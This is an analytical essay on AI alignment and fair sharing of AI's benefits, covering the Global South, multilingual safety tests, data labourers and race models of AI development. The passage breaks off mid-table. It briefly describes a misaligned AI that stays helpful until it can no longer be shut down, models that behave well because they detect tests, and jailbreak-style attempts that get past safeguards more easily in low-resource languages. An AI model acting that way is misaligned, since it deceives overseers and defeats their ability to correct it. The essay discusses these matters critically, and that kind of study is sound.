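### Control without sharing, and sharing without control

The table below treats whether humans control an AI system and who gains from it as separate questions. It assumes that a system beyond human control has aims that conflict with ours, although by luck its aims might be good.

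| | Nearly everyone gains | Only a few people gain |
|---|---|---|
| The system tries to do what its operators want, and they can correct it | Aligned in the narrow sense, and also in the broad sense if people can accept how the operators use it | Aligned in the narrow sense, but not in the broad sense if that requires fair shares |
| The system has conflicting aims, and nobody can correct it | Not aligned in either sense, however much people gain first | Not aligned in either sense |

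#### AI that obeys only a few people

Rulers and owners have always depended on other people's cooperation. A king who stopped paying his soldiers might lose his throne, and a factory owner needs workers who turn up. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and factory workers without ever refusing an order would remove this check on power. Alignment in the narrow sense, where a system reliably does what its operator wants, would make the danger worse, since nobody could safely rely on an army of machines that sometimes ignored its commander. This is one reason not to treat "aligned" as meaning "safe". Matuschak's *AI alignment* uses the term in the narrow sense but warns that "Aligned AI still poses terrible risk."

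Now suppose that the owners are generous and pay every person on Earth $10,000 a year. Most people in poorer countries would be far richer than they are today. But the owners could stop the payments next year, and a Malawian who objected could not vote against them, take them to court or threaten to strike. Americans might be able to vote to tax the owners, if the companies were American and the government still had the power to tax them. So the money from AI could be shared widely while nearly everyone remained at the mercy of a few people. If alignment means that AI is acceptable to everyone, it depends on who has power as well as who receives income.

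#### AI that enriches everyone and then escapes control

Suppose instead that for ten years AI brings cheap medicine and good teaching to every village, and incomes in the poorest countries triple, but the most capable systems have other goals throughout. Christiano's stock example on AXRP was an AI system that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. A patient system of that kind would have good reason to be helpful until people could no longer switch it off, which in this scenario happens in the eleventh year.

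By Christiano's definition, the systems were misaligned all along, even though nobody had noticed. Gabriel could hardly call them aligned either, because he expects people in Rawls's thought experiment to want AI to be safe. Wide benefits are therefore not enough for alignment in either sense, and the dispute is only about whether they are necessary.

The ten good years would still have been good for people such as a child whom an AI-designed vaccine saved from malaria. But the benefits might also have made the disaster harder to prevent. A government whose hospitals and schools depended on these systems would have been reluctant to turn them off on the basis of a researcher's suspicions, and the more countries depended on them, the more governments would have had to agree to a shutdown.

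### Does everyone have a claim to benefit?

Even if fair distribution isn't part of what makes a system aligned, the people who control AI may still owe everyone else a fair share of its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend this view, beginning with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and forceps became standard only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in the 1720s. When a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. The seat belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

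Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply the claim to material benefit to *advanced technologies*, meaning those that could transform many parts of life and do enormous good. A theoretical opportunity to benefit isn't enough, so a free website doesn't satisfy the claim for a villager who has no way to open it. They give five arguments for the claim and don't present any of them as decisive alone.

#### Human rights

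People have rights to essentials such as food, health care and education. They often cannot get these without modern technology, so those who control the technology may have a duty to provide it. This idea comes partly from the Global South, since Latin American delegates championed the part of Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science.

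Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that hardly any rights depend on AI yet, but they expect this to change if AI becomes as basic as electricity, because what people can claim as a decent minimum rises with the technology of their time. They also argue that when governments fail in a duty that has traditionally been theirs, it passes to whoever is able to help, including companies. They acknowledge that their argument no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met, but this limit has little practical importance while more than a billion people still lack essential goods and services.

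They favour technology over aid partly because technology can bypass failing institutions, as mobile phones often have. AI looks less promising here, because a family with no electricity or schooling can do little with a chatbot. Their right to benefit from AI may amount mainly to a right to what they need to use it.

#### Beneficence

If someone can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. People who reject utilitarianism can accept this premise, and it seems to apply to a company that could share a powerful technology with billions of people.

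But advanced AI is very expensive to build, so the cost doesn't look small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gain, which could be vast. Some philosophers think the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that this view needs more scrutiny. They could add that once a company has built a system, the relevant cost is that of letting more people use it, which may be small. But companies that expected to give away the gains from every new system would build fewer of them. The argument therefore supports sharing the gains only to the extent that companies still have a reason to invest, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept.

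#### The circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair when some are worse off than others through no fault of their own. If the fortunate have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness, and technology strongly affects people's chances in life, they should use technology to reduce it.

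Gabriel and Kasirzadeh focus on technology rather than money because access to inventions such as electricity has shaped whole economies, and because rich countries aren't making the transfers that might achieve the same end. A libertarian such as the philosopher Robert Nozick would raise a deeper objection, that bad luck may be sad, but it doesn't follow that people who did nothing to cause it must put it right. The two sides more or less reach a standoff on this point. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh insist that unfairness gives us weighty reasons to act, and they rely on their remaining arguments to persuade people who disagree.

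#### The shared stock of knowledge

AI developers rely on public universities, power grids, centuries of mathematics, data that other people produced and minerals that miners dug up. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who profit from this common effort owe a fair return to the people who sustain it.

Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public benefit needn't pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A more awkward problem is that some people, such as young children and remote islanders, seem to contribute almost nothing. The reply is that nobody could trace every contribution, so in practice the best way to compensate contributors is to benefit everyone.

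That supports paying everyone something, but not necessarily paying poor people much. People whose languages have few books or websites have probably supplied little of the text used to train AI, so if contributions determine shares, they would be owed less than English speakers. Arguments from need or luck don't have this consequence, so they give the very poorest a stronger claim.

#### Global economic institutions

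Many philosophers think principles of distributive justice apply to institutions that organize cooperation, enforce rules and deeply affect people who never chose to join. The world economy does all of this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue this economy is also unjust, because hunger affects 650 million people and some trade rules protect industries in rich countries while destabilizing those in poor ones. Sharing the gains from technology is one way to make up for this.

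On a narrower view, distributive justice applies only within a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that global institutions now have the features that made justice relevant to states, and that the world economy fails to meet even weaker standards than those we apply within states. A critic might say that rich governments should reform trade instead of asking AI companies to compensate for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that the responsibility probably falls on governments first, but they think technology companies share it because they profit from the system and have the power to help. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would share this responsibility.

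#### What the inventor can keep

One objection to all five arguments is that inventors made the technology and may therefore keep what it earns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept part of this, since Article 27 also protects authors' interests and people who contribute more may deserve more. But they deny that inventors may keep all the benefits.

Libertarians often base property rights on self-ownership, arguing that you own what you make because you own yourself. But owning yourself mainly concerns you, while a property right obliges everyone else to leave the thing alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask how one person's work could impose that obligation on billions of people who never agreed to it, particularly if some of them helped produce the thing or have their own claims to it.

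According to the argument from beneficence, the Chamberlens were wrong to let people die when sharing the forceps design would have saved them. A defender could reply that the family took nothing from anyone, since without the Chamberlens those mothers would have had no forceps at all. That is a fair answer to a charge of theft, but it doesn't address the argument from beneficence.

#### Why a claim to benefit is not a theory of alignment

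The five arguments make a good case that AI companies and rich governments owe poor people something, but they are vague about how much. They also don't settle whether to provide it through free access, low prices, or a "Windfall Trust" that would pay out part of AI's profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set aside who should govern a technology and how to control its risks, though they think both probably matter.

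To get from their view to the conceptual claim, we would have to add that an AI system is aligned only if everyone gets what they are owed, and none of the five arguments supports that. The duties they describe fall on those who develop, fund, manage and regulate technology, and a company can fail in its duties while its software works perfectly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also restrict their claim to technologies that we can expect to do enormous good, so to apply it to advanced AI they have to assume that advanced AI won't end in catastrophe.

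They also mention, but don't develop, another argument that would connect benefits to risk, which is that people endangered by a new technology may deserve compensation. If AI caused a global disaster, farmers in Malawi would be among the victims, although they never agreed to take the risk. Paying them would compensate them for the risk, but it wouldn't make the disaster less likely, and the money would be of no use to them afterwards.

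### Who decides, as well as who receives

Some critics think material benefit is not enough. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) starts from *coloniality*, the patterns of power between colonizers and colonized that have outlasted colonial rule. Some of its examples of these patterns in AI concern people who lose out, such as workers who label training data for very low pay. Others concern who makes the decisions. The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its political tools in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. The paper calls this *ethics dumping*, in which organizations do abroad what the law or public opinion would stop them doing at home. Providing useful technology to Nigerians and Kenyans afterwards would not have made this right.

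Mohamed and colleagues see a similar imbalance in how countries write the rules. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they felt it did not reflect their interests. Mohamed and colleagues want communities to help design the systems that will affect them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also favour developing AI with people whom markets have neglected, but as a way to produce benefits. Mohamed and colleagues also value it for shifting power, which matters to them in its own right.

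This approach offers an answer to the puzzle about the two copies of one model. Mohamed and colleagues use "AI" to mean both the technology and the institutions around it. In that sense, a family's monopoly is part of the AI, and we can call the whole arrangement misaligned even if the software is fine. But "misaligned" then covers both faults that engineers can fix and faults that only governments can fix.

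Giving poorer countries more say over AI does not necessarily give their people more say. Several of the systems that worry Mohamed and colleagues belong to governments in the Global South, such as predictive policing in New Delhi and a biometric identity scheme in Kenya. The researchers warn against reducing everything to a divide between North and South, and against speaking for the oppressed. A Kenyan who fears her own government's use of AI would gain little if that government joined international negotiations on AI.

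Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI grew out of a Western view that identifies personhood with rationality. In *Ubuntu*, a family of philosophical traditions in sub-Saharan Africa, people instead become persons through their relationships with others. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Mhlambi's paper of the same name treats the harms of AI, especially of automated decisions, as violations of this relational personhood. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a program that lends more money to more people, but nobody has to listen to the applicants it rejects or explain the decision to them. Customers have gained if we count only money, but for Mhlambi the loss of the relationship between applicant and loan officer would matter too.

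He also thinks it is fine for this way of building AI to take time. A process that seeks fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow", he said in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020). Someone who hopes AI will reach poor patients quickly may find this hard to accept, since people who need a diagnosis this year would suffer from the delay. Consensus can also give stubborn or powerful members of a community a veto.

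Even people sympathetic to Ubuntu have criticized appeals to it. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that many writers list familiar worries about AI, introduce Ubuntu as the remedy, and never show how it changes the analysis. One way to test this is to look for a case where Ubuntu leads to a different answer, and the generous owners who pay everyone $10,000 a year seem to be one. Their payments might satisfy a claim to material benefit, but a few people would give and everyone else could only receive. Ubuntu explains what is wrong with that even if the payments never stop. A liberal who cares about domination would also object, but mainly because the owners *could* stop paying.

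However, giving people a say in decisions about AI does not guarantee safety. People around the world could deliberate fairly about an AI system, approve it by a large majority and still be wrong about what it will do. Their consent would make the decision more legitimate, which matters a great deal if things go badly, but it would not help them find out what the system's goals are.

### What a wider definition can hide

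The main danger in making alignment cover everything we want from AI is that counting wider access as progress on alignment makes unsolved safety problems easier to overlook. A company could translate its chatbot into Swahili, cut its prices in Africa and report progress on alignment. Both steps might do a lot of good, but neither would show whether the company's most capable system would let people shut it down.

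The narrow definition of alignment can also mislead people. When a company announces that its AI is aligned, the public may think the AI will be good for them, although the company means only that it follows instructions. Christiano's later term, *intent alignment*, avoids some of this confusion. People who want AI's benefits to be shared fairly could say so directly instead of including fairness in the definition of "alignment", where engineers may take it for a technical requirement and voters may not notice it.

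Gabriel gives a good reason not to leave the moral questions until the technical problem is solved. He doubts that engineers will be able to build an obedient system and then load whatever values people choose, because the method of building it may limit which values it can take. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This fits moral theories based on maximizing some good, but fits less easily with rights, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would produce more good overall. If poor people need AI that will not sacrifice them for a larger total benefit, researchers should be working on that now. But this argument concerns only what a system learns to respect, and no training method determines who owns the company or where its profits go.

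Fair distribution also depends on control more than control depends on fair distribution. AI could obey its owners in an unfair society. But if AI systems ran the hospitals and paid out the dividends, people could rely on a fair share only if those systems were really trying to do what people had asked. A system that shared its gains for reasons of its own might stop when those reasons no longer applied.

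## Are AI systems as safe for people in poorer countries?

People in poorer countries often use AI systems that companies tested mainly for users elsewhere. A system that works well in English may work badly in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A clinic there may also have fewer ways to catch the system's mistakes. Poor people could benefit a good deal from AI and still face more danger from it than rich people do.

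### Why developers test some languages more than others

Testing a chatbot in a poor community's language costs about as much as testing it in a rich community's. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper testing costs $2 million a year per language, mostly to pay native speakers to write questions and judge the answers, and that each community has eight million people. In the rich one, one person in ten pays $200 a year for the chatbot, which brings in $160 million. In the poor one, only one in a thousand does, which brings in $1.6 million. A company that cared only about profit would test only the rich community's language, although bad advice about a child's fever is just as dangerous in both.

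Customers in rich countries also have regulators that can fine a company and journalists who can embarrass it. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). He was talking about companies in general, but his complaint applies most strongly in countries where no regulator could impose a penalty. Social media offers a precedent. The commentary *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* says that Facebook pursued growth in Myanmar without the staff to meet local needs, and argues that use of the site contributed significantly to the genocide of the Rohingya.

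A *low-resource language* has little text or speech available for training and testing AI, though it may have many speakers. Igbo has about 45 million, yet Ohuoba, Sharoff and Walker (2024) class it as very low-resource. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN set up, estimates in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that more than 1,000 languages already have the social, economic and digital foundations they need but remain unserved, so missing data can't be the whole reason they are unserved. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) notes that AI development often overlooks languages with "limited commercial viability".

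UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that safeguards work less well in neglected languages, and that using AI in these languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and their software tends to split text in these languages into more tokens.

### What tests in other languages have found

Developers could reasonably skip most of this testing if good behaviour in English carried over to other languages. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan, Britain and elsewhere tested whether it does. They translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi, and gave them to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts concerned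 privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Another AI model graded the answers, human reviewers checked them, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Both models usually did slightly worse in languages other than English, but their results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate manipulation. The models also did worse in Mandarin and Japanese than in English, so poverty cannot explain the whole gap. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% and 14%.

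The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would want to see the Swahili results, because English scores would not show this gap.

When a reviewer asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, the model produced incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and placed the actress Reese Witherspoon in Reykjavik. Invented or meaningless answers were more common in Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, and it is hard to judge the safety of an answer that makes no sense. Automated grading was not a dependable substitute for native speakers. The AI grader's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 15% of Telugu answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones, most often because the grader accepted answers that opened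 with a warning but then gave harmful content.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They tested only two models, mostly relied on a single run, and had few reviewers for each language. They also tested only languages that the participating institutes could read, which left out most of the smallest ones. Msingi AI's *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* reports almost no safety research on truly low-resource languages.

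Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, based on four studies they helped conduct. For one, they helped translate 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts into ten languages and tested several open models, including Llama and Qwen. The models gave far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The institutes found only a modest gap, perhaps because many of their prompts were innocent, while Banerjee and colleagues drew theirs from people's attempts to make models misbehave. Both groups found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages, but how much weaker probably depends on how hard someone is trying to get a harmful response.

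Another of the four studies tested whether factual corrections made to a model in English carry over to seven other languages. Developers can sometimes change a single fact by adjusting a small part of a model, without retraining all of it. These corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a developer corrected an outdated drug dose this way, an English speaker might get the new dose while a Kannada speaker still got the old one. Merging models with different strengths narrowed the gap but did not close it.

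Banerjee and colleagues tested models with questions about 11 cultures, on subjects such as migration, religion and corruption. They found that models that looked safe on ordinary measures of toxicity gave answers that local reviewers considered insensitive or harmful. Training on those reviewers' preferences substantially reduced the problem.

The remedies seem fairly cheap, which makes neglect harder to excuse. In the study of harmful prompts, adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters improved safety in all ten languages without damaging its general abilities. But someone still has to collect the examples and check the results in each language, and this fixed cost discourages companies. The UN panel cites recent studies in which the performance gap between dominant and under-represented languages is not narrowing.

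### Errors in medical translation

When a doctor and a patient share no language, translation errors can seriously harm the patient, for example in instructions for leaving an emergency department. The risk is greater in some languages than in others. Professional interpreters are scarce, and *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) reports that medical staff mostly use general apps such as Google Translate rather than tools built for clinics.

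The UN panel gives alarming examples from Tigrinya, in which machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. These examples don't show how often such mistakes happen, and the harm depends on whether a nurse notices them.

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, ran existing medical texts through a public translation system into Amharic and Tigrinya and classified the mistakes. These most often came from medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language and differences in word order. The researchers then tried two workarounds, rephrasing the original sentence and translating it through a related language. Neither reduced the clinical risk when the underlying system was poor, so even careful users need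 someone to improve the system itself.

Figurative language also causes the opposite problem. At the meeting Digital Watch covered, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that some African languages express "waters have broken" as something like "thrown away water". A system that took these words literally could fail to recognise that a woman is in labour.

Translation tools can work when people adapt them to where they will be used. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI assistant that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, according to the UN panel. The panel also describes an assistant in one country's national health app that was right 93% of the time when deciding how urgently patients needed care, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, which made about twice as many mistakes.

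### Why the language gap matters for alignment

A program that writes "insecticides" instead of "antibiotics" has made a mistake, like Christiano's apple-buying assistant, but it isn't misaligned in the narrow sense. When a safeguard works in English but fails in Bengali, the problem is closer to misalignment, because the model may understand a harmful request well enough to answer it and still not decline.

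Developers teach a model to decline such requests by rewarding it for doing so on many examples, mostly in English. They hope it learns a general rule, such as not helping anyone commit a violent crime. But training rewards only the answers, and many rules would give the same answers on those examples. The model might learn a narrower rule that depends partly on how English speakers phrase things. It would then pass tests in English, and its developers might discover the problem only when people wrote to it in Bengali.

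People who worry about advanced AI expect a similar problem in settings that nobody can safely test beforehand, such as when a system works alone for weeks or could resist being switched off. The multilingual tests show that good behaviour can fail to carry over from one language to another even in ordinary models with no incentive to deceive anyone.

However, they are only modest evidence about the harder case. Anyone who hires a Telugu speaker can find a failure in Telugu, and developers can fix it with Telugu examples. But a system that behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested might pass in every language. The UN panel reports that models are already learning to detect tests. If a model tested as equally safe in all the world's 7,000 languages, that would be some evidence that it had learned a general rule, but it might still be behaving well only because it recognized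 the tests.

### The people who label the data

Workers in poorer countries supply some of the examples and ratings used to train AI models. Some label images or remove harmful material. Others compare two chatbot answers and choose the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns the raters' preferences, including any bad habits they had.

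GIZ, Germany's development agency, says in *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026) that AI relies on millions of such workers, disproportionately in the Global South. High youth unemployment and weak regulation make it easy for companies to send the work there. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, some of whom are organizers in the African Content Moderators Union, describe the working conditions as precarious.

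Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them to train an AI system. He told the news agency AFP that nobody provided mental health support. The work generally pays just a few dollars, according to the AFP report, which CTV News published as *Gruelling low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. In 2025, Equal Times reported that workers in the Philippines whom Scale AI employed to label data for Google's self-driving car division said they earned less than the legal minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave. SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinationals, includes Equal Times in its collection of sources.

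Long chains of subcontractors make it hard to tell who is responsible for workers. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* explains that the outsourcing firm Sama employs workers to serve Meta, while Scale AI's platform Outlier hires independent contractors paid by the task. Other contracts pass through subsidiaries or shell companies, so a worker with a complaint may have no office to take it to. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute that laws may exist but nobody enforces them.

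Kenyan data workers have begun to organize. Kanyugi and nine others formed a collective at the end of 2023 and hoped to start a trade union. That proved difficult in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association instead, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. The association now has about 800 members and has surveyed data workers' pay and conditions in Kenya with WageIndicator. 404 Media reports that workers have also repeatedly sued Sama over low pay. But companies can leave the country, and Meta was withdrawing while the survey was under way.

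Rich countries have similar disputes. SOMO cites reports that American workers improving Google's Gemini models complained about pay and conditions and were then fired by the contractor GlobalLogic. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who trained AI for Meta through the contractor Covalen went on strike.

Bad working conditions for raters could plausibly produce worse AI, especially if they lead raters to make the same mistakes. If three raters each choose the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all three are rushing and prefer whichever answer sounds more confident, they will make the same mistake, hiring more raters won't help, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

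There is little direct evidence on whether raters' working conditions affect the models trained on their ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes testimony that moderators had to judge material quickly and could lose pay for missing targets, even when the material was complex and unclear. That gives workers a reason to guess which answers will be scored as correct, but it doesn't show what happened to any model. Even the safety institutes' reviewers, who worked under quite different conditions, occasionally changed their minds when they reread the same prompt. Researchers could test the effect of these conditions by giving the same rating tasks to workers under different pay and time limits, training a model on each set of ratings, and comparing the results.

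This labour may also become less important, since the UN panel says developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback as good human labels become scarce. Workers who look at corpses all day deserve decent pay and medical help whether or not their treatment affects the models.

### Why the same failure can do more damage

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) of Research ICT Africa distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when an institution uses it. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in places without the working courts, capable regulators and reliable electricity that the tests assume. Suppose two countries use the same program to decide who receives welfare payments, and it wrongly rejects 1% of applicants in both. If only one country has an appeals office, a wrongly rejected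 family may go without money for a few weeks there, but for years in the other country.

Attacks that use AI can also do more harm in poorer countries, which often have less *resilience*, a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. Suppose criminals use AI to lock the computers of two hospitals that each see 300 patients a day. The one in a richer country has backups and specialists on call, and recovers in two days. The one in a poorer country has neither and takes twenty days, so the attack disrupts 6,000 visits instead of 600. It may also be the only hospital in its district, while patients in the richer country can go to another. In an epidemic, a country with few laboratories will notice the outbreak later, and one with few hospital beds will lose more of the people who fall ill.

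Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect advanced AI to affect vulnerable Global South countries disproportionately, partly because their state institutions are weak. The UN panel also points to reliance on foreign software and a lack of local data. These are sensible inferences from what such countries lack, but they don't rest on comparisons of how the same AI failure turned out in two places. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) says harms there are under-documented. One of the few large figures comes from the UN panel, which reports that people have turned the images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries into sexual deepfakes. The figure shows a serious problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is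 worse than in rich countries.

Poverty sometimes protects people from cyberattacks too, because hackers can't reach records that a clinic keeps on paper. The most exposed countries may be those that have moved their payments, identity records and hospitals online faster than they have trained people to defend these systems.

### Will defences spread cheaply?

An optimist might argue that poorer countries don't need to invent their own defences, because rich countries and AI companies will develop them and software costs almost nothing to copy.

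When AI helps make widely used software more secure, people in poorer countries can benefit too. According to the UN panel, Mozilla used advanced AI models to find flaws in its Firefox browser and made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A clinic in Malawi that updates Firefox gets the same fixes as a bank in New York, for free.

But the clinic has to install the update, which requires a working connection, affordable data and a computer that the software still supports. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and then attack machines that haven't been updated, so slow updating can become more dangerous as other people's defences improve. A fix to Firefox also won't repair a hospital records system that a small local firm wrote. The firm would need access to a strong AI model, and developers have limited the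 models most capable of cyber-defence to selected partners because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The restriction may make everyone safer on balance, but it leaves the firm in Malawi with weaker tools than a large American bank.

Many other defences can't be copied. A hospital needs engineers to restore its power and nurses who can work without its computers. A plan for an epidemic is easy to translate, but it requires laboratories, vaccines and people whom the public trusts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most people in low-income countries waited far longer for a vaccine than people in rich ones, although the vaccines already existed. So easy copying will probably help poorer countries catch up in protection against flaws in common software, but help them much less in recovering from a serious attack.

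### Does safety slow development?

In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) argue that governments with little money need not choose between adopting AI now and making it safe. In their view, people will use AI only if they trust it, and that trust depends on safeguards that suit local conditions. Trained staff, laws and safety agencies also help a country build its own AI industry and rely less on foreign companies' judgement. Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that, in extreme scenarios, investing in safety and security now could perhaps lead to exponential growth.

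Their case is strongest for tools such as medical translators. A hospital gains nothing from a translator that confuses antibiotics with insecticides, and a single widely reported death might put patients off better tools for years. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, wants governments to use procurement to shape the market, for instance by refusing to buy a health tool until the seller has tested it in the languages patients speak.

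The link between trust and adoption is less certain, and the suggestion of exponential growth is speculation. Wiaterek and Perlo themselves cite a Reuters article about a survey in which emerging economies led the world in trusting AI. If people there already trust it, distrust may not be what holds adoption back, and the high cost of data and lack of electricity look like bigger obstacles. Safeguards would still be valuable, mainly to protect people who might otherwise trust AI too much.

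Safety requirements can also reduce access to AI. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, pointed out that it is hard to extend careful evaluation with local communities to thousands of languages. If a government required full testing in every language a company offered, the company might withdraw the languages that brought in the least revenue. Sharing the cost would make that less likely. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford a sophisticated one on their own. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, major AI companies also committed to sharing usage data and developing multilingual benchmarks.

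With this kind of help, a country can adopt a particular AI tool without much trade-off between safety and development. Controlling frontier AI remains a separate problem.

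## Would sharing the gains make AI developers more careful?

A company can often release an AI system sooner by testing it less. If it expects most of the profit to go to whoever finishes first, it may take risks that it would avoid without rivals, even though a catastrophe would hurt it too. Sharing the profit might therefore make developers more careful. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such races, and in these models the effect of sharing depends heavily on who receives a share.

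### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

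A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is *enmity*, or how much worse it is for the team to lose to a rival than to win. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating its rival, for example because losing would bankrupt it.

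Each team chooses the safety level that suits it best, given what the others choose. If nobody knows any team's capability, *n* teams all settle on a safety level of µ/(en), or on 1 if that is smaller. More enmity (*e*) or more teams mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners. The table applies the model's formulas with µ set at 1.

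| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column, most of all when there are only two teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about each other's progress. When everyone can see that the second team is close behind, the leader has to cut its own safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake.

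That is a weak argument for secrecy, because these teams choose only once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In this model, hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between racing teams by having them build trust, share technologies or merge projects. A gift to a country that isn't racing would affect safety only if it changed how the teams felt about winning and losing.

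### Why the recipient matters

A simpler race, with invented figures, shows how much difference the recipient makes. Two teams choose safety levels s₁ and s₂, and the chance of disaster is again 1 minus the winner's level. Without a disaster, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Team 1 wins with probability

1/2 + (s₂ − s₁)/(2m),

so equally safe teams have equal chances, and a team that is less safe than its rival by m is certain to win.

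Suppose both teams have chosen the same level, s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/(2m). Winning rather than losing is worth W − L, but only if there is no disaster, so the cut brings an expected gain of d × s(W − L)/(2m). On the other hand, the team was going to win half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to lose W in a disaster. That costs it d × W/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which gives

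s = mW/(W − L),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues found for two teams without information, if µ is 2m and enmity is 1 − L/W.

Let m be 0.4, W be 1 and L be 0.2. Both teams choose a safety level of 0.50, so there is a 50% chance that they cause a disaster. The next table shows what happens if they agree beforehand on different ways to share the prize.

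| Agreement | Winner ends up with | Loser ends up with | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
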